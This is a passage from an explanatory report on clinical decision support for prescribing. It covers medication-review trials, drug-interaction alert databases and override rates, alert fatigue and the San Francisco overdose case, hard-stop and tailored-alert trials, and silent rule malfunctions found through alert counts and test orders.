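Sallevelt and colleagues report that doctors and pharmacists in geriatric units usually reach the same result when they apply the criteria to the same patient. They note that little is known about doctors with less experience of reviewing drugs, whom software is supposed to help.

Observational studies have also linked inappropriate prescribing to adverse drug reactions, falls and hospital admissions. These links are weak evidence that changing the prescriptions would help. The sickest patients take the most drugs, so they are more likely to match a criterion, and they are also more likely to end up in hospital, even if the prescribing it flags does no harm.

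Early trials were more encouraging. *Interventions to improve the appropriate use of polypharmacy in older people*, a Cochrane review, describes a trial by Gallagher and colleagues in which fewer patients had prescriptions that matched STOPP criteria, both at discharge and six months later. A later single-hospital trial by O'Connor and colleagues measured harm. A doctor applied the first version of the criteria by hand and explained the results to the treating doctors face to face. According to O'Mahony and colleagues, these doctors followed 81% of the STOPP and 87% of the START recommendations, and patients had significantly fewer adverse drug reactions in hospital. The next question was whether software could achieve the same in many hospitals without an expert on every ward.

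### SENATOR and OPERAM

Two large European trials, SENATOR and OPERAM, tested software that applied the second version of the criteria. SENATOR tested the software's advice with little human help. According to *Diabetes mellitus increases risk of adverse drug reactions and death*, the trial enrolled acutely ill patients between July 2016 and February 2018, and excluded those on geriatric wards, whose doctors already specialise in prescribing for older patients. Researchers entered each patient's illnesses, drugs and test results into a database. They then placed the software's advice in the patient's medical record, according to the trial's protocol, *The effect of SENATOR*. The treating doctors received the advice once and could ignore it without doing anything, whereas a prescriber has to override a pop-up alert.

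*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) tested a process in which a research doctor and a pharmacist used the software to review each patient's drugs. They discussed the recommendations with the hospital doctor and the patient, and later sent a report to the patient's general practitioner. The full process averaged 97 minutes per patient. The researchers randomised hospital doctors instead of patients, so that a doctor who learned from the advice would not also treat the comparison group.

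| | SENATOR | OPERAM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,537, aged 65 or over | 2,008, aged 70 or over |
| Hospitals | 6 | 4 |
| Unit of randomisation | Patient | Hospital doctor (110 groups of patients) |
| Main outcome | Probable or certain adverse drug reaction within 14 days | First drug-related hospital admission within 12 months |
| Patients with the outcome, software group | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Patients with the outcome, usual care | 24.8% | 22.4% |
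| Relative effect (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.77 to 1.24) | Hazard ratio 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) |
| Recommendations followed | About 15% | About 42% |

A ratio below 1 favours the software. Neither trial found a clear benefit, but both intervals are compatible with a reduction of up to 23% or with some harm.

The OPERAM figure of 42% is the average number of recommendations doctors carried out per patient (1.16) divided by the average number made (2.75). Blum and colleagues emphasise that, by two months, doctors had followed at least one recommendation for 62% of the patients who had any. The 62% is not comparable with SENATOR's 15%, because a patient with five recommendations counts as a success if the doctor follows only one.

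### Why the trials did not reduce harm

Doctors in SENATOR ignored most of the advice, so the trial provides little information about whether the criteria prevent drug reactions. It does show that placing a report in the record is a poor way to change prescriptions.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the review in OPERAM reduced inappropriate prescribing, but their comparison of the two groups does not support this. After two months, 41.8% of patients in the software group were taking a drug that counted as overuse, compared with 42.1% under usual care. In the software group, 70.1% were missing a drug they should have been taking, compared with 71.4% under usual care. The average number of long-term drugs was also about the same. The percentages are crude, because a patient with three unnecessary drugs still counts as overtreated after the doctor stops two of them. Even so, if the two groups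 were taking much the same drugs, similar admission rates are not surprising.

In a separate analysis of patients whose doctors had stopped at least one drug as advised, the hazard ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.19. This weakly suggests a benefit but cannot establish one, because doctors may have been more willing to change the drugs of healthier patients.

Unfollowed advice is probably not the whole explanation, because two trials that did change prescribing showed no clear reduction in harm. Hospital Healthcare reported on a trial from McGill University in Canada in which patients took fewer inappropriate drugs but had no fewer adverse drug events. Hospital Pharmacy Europe described a trial of another decision support tool, which reduced the number of drugs that older people took. Over two years, 44.6% of patients in the group using the tool died or had an unplanned hospital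 admission, compared with 48.4% under usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither trial tested the OPERAM software, but they suggest that stopping drugs on a list has at most a modest effect on serious harm.

One reason may be that many of the rules concern minor problems. STOPP A1 accounted for 828 of OPERAM's 2,331 recommendations. This rule is hard to automate, but a doctor and a pharmacist who could question the patient were able to apply it. It most often flagged antacids and mineral supplements, and stopping these will seldom prevent a hospital admission. Another common recommendation was to give laxatives to patients taking opioids. Doctors often didn't follow the advice most likely to prevent admissions. They followed only 24% of recommendations to start an ACE inhibitor for heart failure or coronary disease, and 23% of those to start a statin for diseased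 arteries. They may have been reluctant to add drugs for patients who already took about ten.

O'Mahony and colleagues cite a later analysis of OPERAM in which more than half of the software's recommendations were not clinically relevant to the patient. Ignoring some of the advice may therefore have been good judgement, and following more of it would not necessarily have been better for patients. The criteria also have gaps. In *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review*, most of the problems found in full reviews of older patients' drugs matched no STOPP or START criterion.

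The timing of SENATOR's advice added to the problem, because it arrived when patients were acutely ill, and half of them left hospital within about six days. Stopping a benzodiazepine may prevent falls in the long run, but withdrawal can be dangerous for someone who is already very sick. OPERAM's patients often wanted to discuss changes with their general practitioner, who had a written report but no direct contact with the research team. Over the following year, other doctors could also restart old drugs or add new ones.

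To address this, a Danish trial with 1,499 patients added patient interviews and follow-up calls after discharge. According to Blum and colleagues, readmissions for any cause within 180 days fell by about a quarter (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.62 to 0.90). The reduction in drug-related readmissions was similar but uncertain (0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.08). As with the Texas algorithm, the extra contact may have helped patients regardless of which drugs they took.

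The OPERAM researchers also chose a very ambitious target, recruiting enough patients to detect a 30% reduction in drug-related admissions. Their reviewers judged only 41% of these admissions preventable, meaning that overuse, underuse or misuse of drugs might have caused them. Many of the others would have resulted from side effects of drugs the patients needed. To achieve a 30% reduction, the medication review would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of the preventable admissions. Doctors carried out fewer than half of the recommendations, so a reduction of that size was unlikely even if every rule was sound.

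## Drug interaction alerts and why clinicians override them

A drug interaction alert interrupts the doctor during ordering, unlike the reports in SENATOR. It warns that two drugs may harm the patient when taken together, for example by causing bleeding. Doctors override most of these alerts, often for good reasons.

### How suppliers grade drug pairs

Hospitals can buy interaction rules from commercial suppliers such as First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum. Each drug pair in these knowledge bases usually has a severity grade, and many also have a grade for the strength of the evidence. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) sets out how Micromedex and the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard UK reference, define these grades.

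| | BNF | Micromedex |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, highest grade | Severe: may threaten life or do permanent harm | Contraindicated: prescribers should not combine the drugs |
| Second grade | Moderate: may cause considerable distress or partly incapacitate the patient | Major: may threaten life or require treatment to prevent serious harm |
| Third grade | Mild: unlikely to concern most patients | Moderate: may worsen the patient's condition or require a change of treatment |
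| Fourth grade | Unknown: predicted, but with too little evidence to guess the outcome | Minor: limited effects |
| Evidence, strongest to weakest | Formal studies; a few case reports; theory | Controlled studies; strong documentation without good controlled studies; poor documentation with a pharmacological reason for suspicion |

Severity and evidence are separate ratings, so a drug pair can have a high severity grade even if the evidence is a test-tube experiment or the behaviour of a related drug. The BNF and Micromedex also grade severity differently, so a life-threatening interaction belongs in the BNF's top grade but may be in Micromedex's second.

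Suppliers disagree even about which pairs to list. Kontsioti and colleagues combined these two sources with the French medicines agency's official list and found 121,351 pairs. Of these, 78% appeared in only one source and 6% in all three. The sources cover different drugs, which explains part of the disagreement, but even among drugs that all three include, the sources shared only 16% of the pairs.

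In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against three databases. Micromedex classed 343 of the interactions it found as major, while Lexicomp classed 64 as major. A hospital that showed doctors only major interactions would therefore display about five times as many alerts with Micromedex as with Lexicomp. Micromedex graded the interaction between apixaban (an anticoagulant) and diclofenac (a painkiller) as major, Drugs.com graded it as moderate, and Lexicomp graded it as minor.

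The suppliers agree more about the most dangerous pairs. *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) tested First DataBank, Multum and Micromedex against a US government list of highly significant interactions. All three covered at least 99.8% of the alerts the list would produce. On the same prescriptions, however, they would have generated 25, 84 and 145 alerts per 1,000 respectively. Almost all of that difference must come from pairs outside the government list.

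*An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* attributes such differences to the suppliers' sources, their rating criteria and the level of risk they consider acceptable. Shareef and colleagues add that some suppliers update their databases faster than others.

Concern about liability probably makes the lists longer. If a supplier leaves out a pair that later injures a patient, the omission is easy to identify and could lead to a lawsuit, whereas an alert for a harmless pair takes doctors a few seconds each time it appears. A hospital considering switching off an alert faces the same imbalance. None of these comparisons tested this explanation, though, and alert rates varied nearly sixfold, which suggests that suppliers with similar legal risks can make very different choices.

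A reference work can rate many drug pairs as severe interactions and still have gaps, including for psychiatric drugs. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found that Stockley's rated 37% of its pairs as severe, while the database MediQ rated 0.9% as severe. Yet Stockley's lacked three of the pairs that MediQ rated as severe, including the antidepressant sertraline with cannabidiol. In *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs*, researchers could not find 43 psychiatric drugs in Drugs.com. Software cannot warn about a drug that its knowledge base lacks. In *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals*, Baysari and Raban (2019) caution that prescribers may take the absence of an alert to mean that a prescription is safe.

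### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Suppose that doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 50 would harm the patient. A rule flags 80% of the harmful orders (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones alone (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 of the 50 harmful orders and 995 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 1,035 alerts are for harmful orders, so the positive predictive value is about 4%.

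The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Harmful orders missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 40 | 995 | 10 | 4% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 50 | 995 | 0 | 5% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 40 | about 100 | 10 | 29% |
| Original rule, with 500 harmful orders | 400 | 950 | 100 | 30% |

A rule that caught every harmful order would have almost the same positive predictive value, because the false alerts come from harmless orders, which far outnumber harmful ones. The last row shows that the same rule can be tolerable on a ward where harm is common but a nuisance elsewhere.

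In the original example, a doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time but would let through 40 harmful orders that the software had flagged. The example's alert rate of 1,035 per 10,000 orders is realistic, since it falls between the rates Fung and colleagues calculated for Multum and Micromedex.

As in Lille, a false alert often comes from a rule that ran correctly. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2026 study of prescription-review software, reported that 309 of 310 alerts at one hospital were technically correct, but only 82 were clinically useful.

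### How often clinicians override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert and found override rates from 46% to 96%. For interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Rates vary so much between studies that neither average is a good guide to the rate in a particular hospital.

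Recent studies of single systems show that override rates depend heavily on the type of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 97% of the time, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Reminders made up 42% of the roughly 124,000 alerts. The differences in these rates must partly reflect how serious the problems were at each level, as well as how the alerts were designed.

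Override rates can be much lower when an alert depends on a fact about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency care but 52% in family and internal medicine.

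### Justified and unjustified overrides

Doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice, so a high override rate does not show that they are careless. In all three databases in the study by Shareef and colleagues, the advice for most of the interactions found was to monitor the patient, from 66% in Micromedex to 81% in Drugs.com. A doctor who prescribes both drugs and orders the right blood tests is following that advice, but the software records an override. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons doctors enter for overriding are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before.

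Researchers have to read patients' records to tell good overrides from bad ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate.

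Of the other 158, 34 involved drugs that together increased the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to too much serotonin activity that can occur when a patient takes certain antidepressants with other drugs. Others involved combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

It is hard to say how many overrides are justified in general because reviewers' standards vary. Poly and colleagues list three intensive care studies in which reviewers judged 0%, 82% and 84% of interaction overrides appropriate. Differences between doctors alone can't explain such a wide gap. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their study's criteria consistently. In many studies, reviewers also accepted "will monitor" as a good reason, though a doctor can select it and then forget to monitor the patient.

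Overrides that look like inattention can be deliberate. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could override an alert. Doctors still overrode 65% of the alerts, even after the pharmacist had explained the risk. The study also cites earlier research in which physicians already knew about 82% of the interactions that the software flagged, so many alerts may give doctors no new information.

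### Effects on patients

Two reviews published in October 2025 give different impressions of whether alerts help. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies of interaction alerts, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing. The odds ratio for the harmful interactions they targeted was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the alerts could have prevented a good number of them or none. Deaths were rare and did not clearly differ between the groups.

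*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) was more positive. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies reviewed, and seven of the ten studies that reported patient outcomes found a benefit. But the review included other kinds of alert and some studies without randomisation, and counting favourable studies gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large trial. The estimate from Holbrook and colleagues is the better guide for interaction alerts.

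Ignoring every alert could still be unsafe, because a set of alerts can have little average effect on patients and yet include a few that matter a great deal. Five of the studies Poly and colleagues list looked at adverse drug events, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue could arise in two ways. Doctors may receive too many alerts to give each one enough attention, so on a busy day they might miss even a warning they had never seen before. Or they may get used to a particular alert that keeps returning and seldom matters, and dismiss it by habit even on a quiet day.

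Some evidence supports each explanation. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Ancker and colleagues found that providers paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. This supports the first explanation, although busy visits also tend to involve sicker patients, whose doctors have more to do. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the second process, in which repeated false alerts make overriding a habit and clinicians overlook the true ones.

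Habit and judgement are hard to separate in the painkiller study. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They may have been dismissing a familiar warning, or they may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning is sensible, though a patient who has tolerated the drug before can still have a bleed later.

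The two explanations suggest different remedies. A hospital can reduce the total number of alerts by removing the least useful ones. It can reduce repetition by suppressing alerts for drug combinations that a patient already takes and a clinician has reviewed. Researchers cannot yet say which would help more, partly because, as O'Sullivan and colleagues found, studies have no consistent measure of alert fatigue. Override rates are a poor substitute because they also include alerts that doctors read carefully and disagreed with.

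### The San Francisco overdose

In July 2013, staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). The boy, who had a rare genetic disease, was there for a routine colonoscopy. He had a severe seizure but recovered.

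In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who wrote a book about the case, explains the first mistake. The prescribing doctor did not realise that the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The software therefore multiplied an ordinary dose by the boy's weight, which must have been about 38½ kg.

A doctor dismissed an overdose alert, and the pharmacist then dismissed another. Wachter points out that UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Colleagues had also advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a guide from AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

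A pharmacy robot then packed the tablets. The blog Rough Type argues that a pharmacist or technician packing them by hand would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first packet instead, and the screen confirmed the number. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

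The hospital's investigation, as summarised in KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), found several causes, including a complicated ordering program, a nurse working away from her usual ward, a busy pharmacy, the hospital's culture and alert fatigue. Alert fatigue helps explain why two people dismissed a correct warning, but it did not cause the wrong order.

The later safeguards also depended on that order. The robot packed the number of tablets the order specified, and the barcode system checked the packets against the same order. Neither could detect an error in the order, yet the scan reassured the nurse as if it were an independent check. A limit on the dose the software would accept might have prevented the overdose at the first step. Baysari and Raban recommend a similar safeguard, a menu that offers only suitable doses, to prevent tenfold errors.

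### Short lists of high-priority interactions

A hospital can reduce alerts by interrupting doctors only for the most important drug interactions. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* describes two lists from the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology. One contains high-priority interactions that should trigger an alert in any care setting. Fung and colleagues used this list as their standard. The other list contains interactions that do not need to interrupt anyone.

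Short lists make each alert more likely to matter, but doctors may still override many alerts. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even in hospitals that had greatly reduced their alerts. The Harvard-linked practices had also filtered out unimportant interactions before the study began, and prescribers still overrode 60% of the remaining alerts.

A short list of drug pairs also doesn't account for differences between patients. Two drugs may be safe together at a low dose, or in someone with healthy kidneys, but dangerous otherwise. Baysari and Raban therefore want alerts to depend on age, kidney function, dose and the form of the drug. Such rules could improve specificity without removing every alert for a pair, but they need accurate patient data and take experts more work to write.

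### The near hard stop for warfarin

If doctors ignore alerts they can dismiss, hospitals can make the important ones harder to dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, an anticoagulant, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Septra, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few interactions shown to matter.

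The trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to one of two systems. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, a window that the researchers called a "nearly hard stop" blocked the second order. Clinicians could get past it only by calling the pharmacy or recording that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

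They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes.

| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Delayed or missed treatments linked to the alert | 4 patients | Not reported |

The block was clearly better at stopping the combination. But the university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the near hard stop group had not received a needed drug on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

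The board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned the ethics of a trial that left the comparison group without it.

The trial's main measure did not separate good decisions from harmful ones. It would have counted a clinician who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic as a success, just like one who switched to a safer drug. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The ethics board stopped the trial because of the delays researchers had seen, without an estimate of the bleeding the block might have prevented.

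Clinicians' response rate also fell steadily after the first three months, though it stayed above the comparison group's. The 194 alerts went to 55 clinicians, about 3.5 each, so this alert alone can't have overwhelmed them. They may have become used to it or learned how to get around it.

The hospitals went back to having pharmacists call. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 of its patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop is easier to justify for a combination that no patient should have, or for a dose as extreme as the one in San Francisco. If some patients need the combination, their doctors also need a quick way to order it.

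### Tailored alerts in Dutch intensive care

A Dutch trial removed alerts instead. Researchers made two lists, one of drug combinations risky enough in intensive care to justify an alert and one of combinations that are not. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that they published both for other hospitals to use. Intensive care suits a separate list because staff already watch patients closely and can often manage an interaction that would be dangerous at home.

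The trial included 9,887 patients in nine intensive care units. All the units eventually switched to the tailored alerts, but the researchers randomised the order. This let them compare units that had switched with units that had not, and each unit's results before and after the switch.

Patients in the tailored period received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 before. After adjusting for differences between patients and units, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when a risky combination was unavoidable, and that intensive care stays became shorter.

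This trial is the best evidence that better-chosen alerts change what patients receive. It is weaker evidence that removing alerts caused the change, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a short list, so part of the improvement may come from having any alerts. The main outcome was also the number of risky combinations rather than patients harmed by them.

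### Safer default settings

Hospitals can also prevent some errors without an alert by changing what the ordering screen offers first. Baysari and Raban cite a study of two Australian hospitals in which about 42% of prescribing errors were related to the electronic system, most often because the prescriber selected the wrong item. Selection errors were four times as likely at the hospital whose software required more choices from menus.

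Wang (2026) studied two changes to the default settings in the outpatient departments of a Chinese hospital, using 46 months of data up to July 2026. One filled in a cautious low dose before the doctor typed anything. The other moved the route of administration recommended on the drug's package insert to the top of the menu. Dose errors immediately fell by 39% and route errors by 46%. The confidence intervals were wide, at 12% to 58% for dose and 21% to 64% for route.

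Errors then began to rise, by about 0.9% a month for dose and 2.5% a month for route. At that pace, route errors would return to their earlier level in about two years. Wang could not establish that the defaults were losing their effect, because the change in trend was no longer statistically clear after adjustment for seasonal patterns. The study also had no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused the rise, or part of the original fall. Wang recommends that hospitals recheck their defaults on a schedule.

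A doctor who accepts a low default dose without thinking can also underdose a patient who needs more. Hospitals set defaults before they know who will receive the drug, so a default cannot warn a doctor that a particular patient already takes warfarin.

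## Rules that failed in use: silent faults in Boston and a paid-for opioid alert

Doctors can override a bad alert only if they see it and recognise that it is bad. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two useful reminders failed for more than two years before anyone fixed them. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied doctors with electronic records, had a pain alert that worked as its designers intended, but an opioid maker had paid for it and helped to design it.

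### The amiodarone reminder

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults in the outpatient record system the Boston hospital had built itself. The first involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often makes the thyroid underactive. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so its rule suggested one when a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test on record from the past year.

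The rule failed in stages:

1. The record system identified each drug by a number. Amiodarone's number was 40, and the rule matched only that number.
2. In November 2009 the drug's number changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.
3. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old number in their records, so their doctors still got reminders. Patients who started the drug later had the new number, which the rule did not match.
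4. For the first year the fault had no visible effect, because new patients did not yet qualify for a reminder.
5. After that, reminders became slowly rarer as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.
6. In February 2013 Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and chose this reminder as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

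Wright and colleagues estimate that the system should have shown the reminder 33,293 times during the fault. The reminder appeared 23,519 times, leaving 9,774 missing. Fewer patients were affected, because the same reminder can appear many times for one person. The estimate does not measure how many patients went untested, since a doctor can order the test without a reminder.

### Three more faults at the same hospital

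| Reminder | Cause | Duration | Difference from the expected number | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 too few | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 too few | Researchers graphed old alert counts |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | Many users complained at once |
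| Antiplatelet drug for coronary artery disease | Failure of a separate drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 too many | Users complained |

Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The lead reminder stopped in 2009 because someone had added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to its rule without filling in the values that would satisfy them. The system treated the blank conditions as false, so the rule could never apply.

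The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to discover this. Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule, but their log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the system's automatic log was faulty. Someone removed the conditions in 2011, again without recording it. Wright and colleagues suspect that a member of staff had meant to edit a different rule. If so, any test afterwards would have covered the rule they meant to edit.

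A programmer introduced the upgrade fault while trying to tidy the code. Doctors who opened the record of a healthy two-month-old boy saw suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests, advice that nobody was likely to follow.

The antiplatelet fault was harder to recognise. The rule suggested a drug such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one, and it relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, the service classified no drug as an antiplatelet, so the rule treated every patient with the disease as untreated. A doctor who trusted the reminder could have added a second antiplatelet drug and increased the patient's risk of bleeding. Users reported the problem almost immediately, but the hospital's teams needed nearly three weeks to trace and fix it.

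### What a count of alerts can reveal

After the amiodarone discovery, the team graphed the firing rate of each of the system's 201 active alerts, or how often it appeared per day, and looked for odd patterns. The lead reminder stood out immediately. To estimate the size of each fault, the researchers fitted a straight-line model to the alert's normal days, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends, and compared its prediction with the actual count. During the upgrade fault, for example, a chlamydia screening reminder appeared 5,950 times, while the model predicted 332.

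This method works best for sudden, large changes. The amiodarone reminder appeared about 20 times a day on average during the fault, instead of about 28. Chance alone will often move a daily count of 28 up or down by about 5, so a loss of one or two reminders a day would be hard to see until it had continued for weeks. The researchers also had an advantage over a hospital watching its alerts live, because they could use the counts from after each repair to work out what was normal.

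Some faults do not change the number of alerts. A rule that was wrong from its first day has no normal period to compare with. This probably applies to some of the route-coding faults that Wright and colleagues collected in 2022, where the rule's list of routes was wrong. A rule for a rare but deadly drug combination may produce only two alerts a year, so a month without alerts is not evidence of a fault. Counts can also stay steady while an alert appears for the wrong patients or gives outdated advice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists incorrect medical content as one cause of malfunction, which a graph of daily totals cannot reveal.

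Hospitals can also find some of these faults through interviews, surveys and override records. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018) used these sources, along with firing rates, to collect 68 cases from 14 US sites. If doctors suddenly start dismissing an alert they used to accept, it may be appearing for the wrong patients. Override records don't reveal missing alerts, because doctors can't override an alert that never appears.

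To see whether other hospitals had such problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. Users had reported faults to 24 respondents, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on their decision support's performance. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their checks would catch every fault before it reached users.

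The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, so the survey cannot give a national rate. It may also undercount the problem, because respondents could report only faults that somebody had found.

### Testing software with dangerous orders

A hospital can look for missing alerts by entering dangerous orders for invented patients and checking whether the software warns about them. Unlike a graph of alert counts, this test can show that a rule never worked or was never written.

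The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that assesses hospital safety, runs a test of this kind. Becker's Hospital Review's *Report Suggests Potential Dangers From Using Computerized Prescribing Systems* covers an early round at 214 hospitals. On average, the software missed half of the test orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Hospitals did better when they adjusted their systems and took the test again. The software may have become safer, or staff may only have fixed the particular gaps the test exposed.

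Results still varied widely in later years. HealthDay's *Electronic health records fail to detect many medication errors* (2020) describes David Classen and colleagues' analysis of US test results from 2009 to 2018. The test orders were based on real orders that had injured or killed patients.

In England, Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) used a similar test, ePRaSE, in *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*. The study involved 68 pharmacists at 45 National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts and covered 13 prescribing systems. Performance varied considerably even between trusts that used the same system. Much seems to depend on how each trust sets up its system, so buying a well-regarded product does not guarantee safety.

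A test with only dangerous orders would also give high scores to software that warned about everything. The test needs harmless orders too, or hospitals could raise their scores by adding needless warnings, which would worsen alert fatigue.

England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has found similar variation outside these tests. In *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), it warns of unjustified differences in how prescribing software is designed, bought and regulated. In an earlier HSSIB case, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to patient safety, watchdog warns*, a four-year-old girl needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day, but the prescription entered through the electronic system was for 15,000. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) gives an estimate of 712 deaths a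 year in England from medication errors. That figure covers errors of every kind, so it does not show how many deaths better software would prevent.

Reporting schemes collect reports of faults that staff notice in daily work. In 2026 ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, extended its long-running scheme for medical device problems to cover errors by AI tools. Staff can report an error whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates, shares its findings with the person who reported the error, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard.

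ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey covered many kinds of tool, including programs that write up consultations, so it is weak evidence about drug advice. The large share who were unsure also suggests that any voluntary reporting scheme will miss some errors, because people can report only those they recognise. The Boston doctors, for example, did not notice that reminders were missing.

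### The alert an opioid maker paid for

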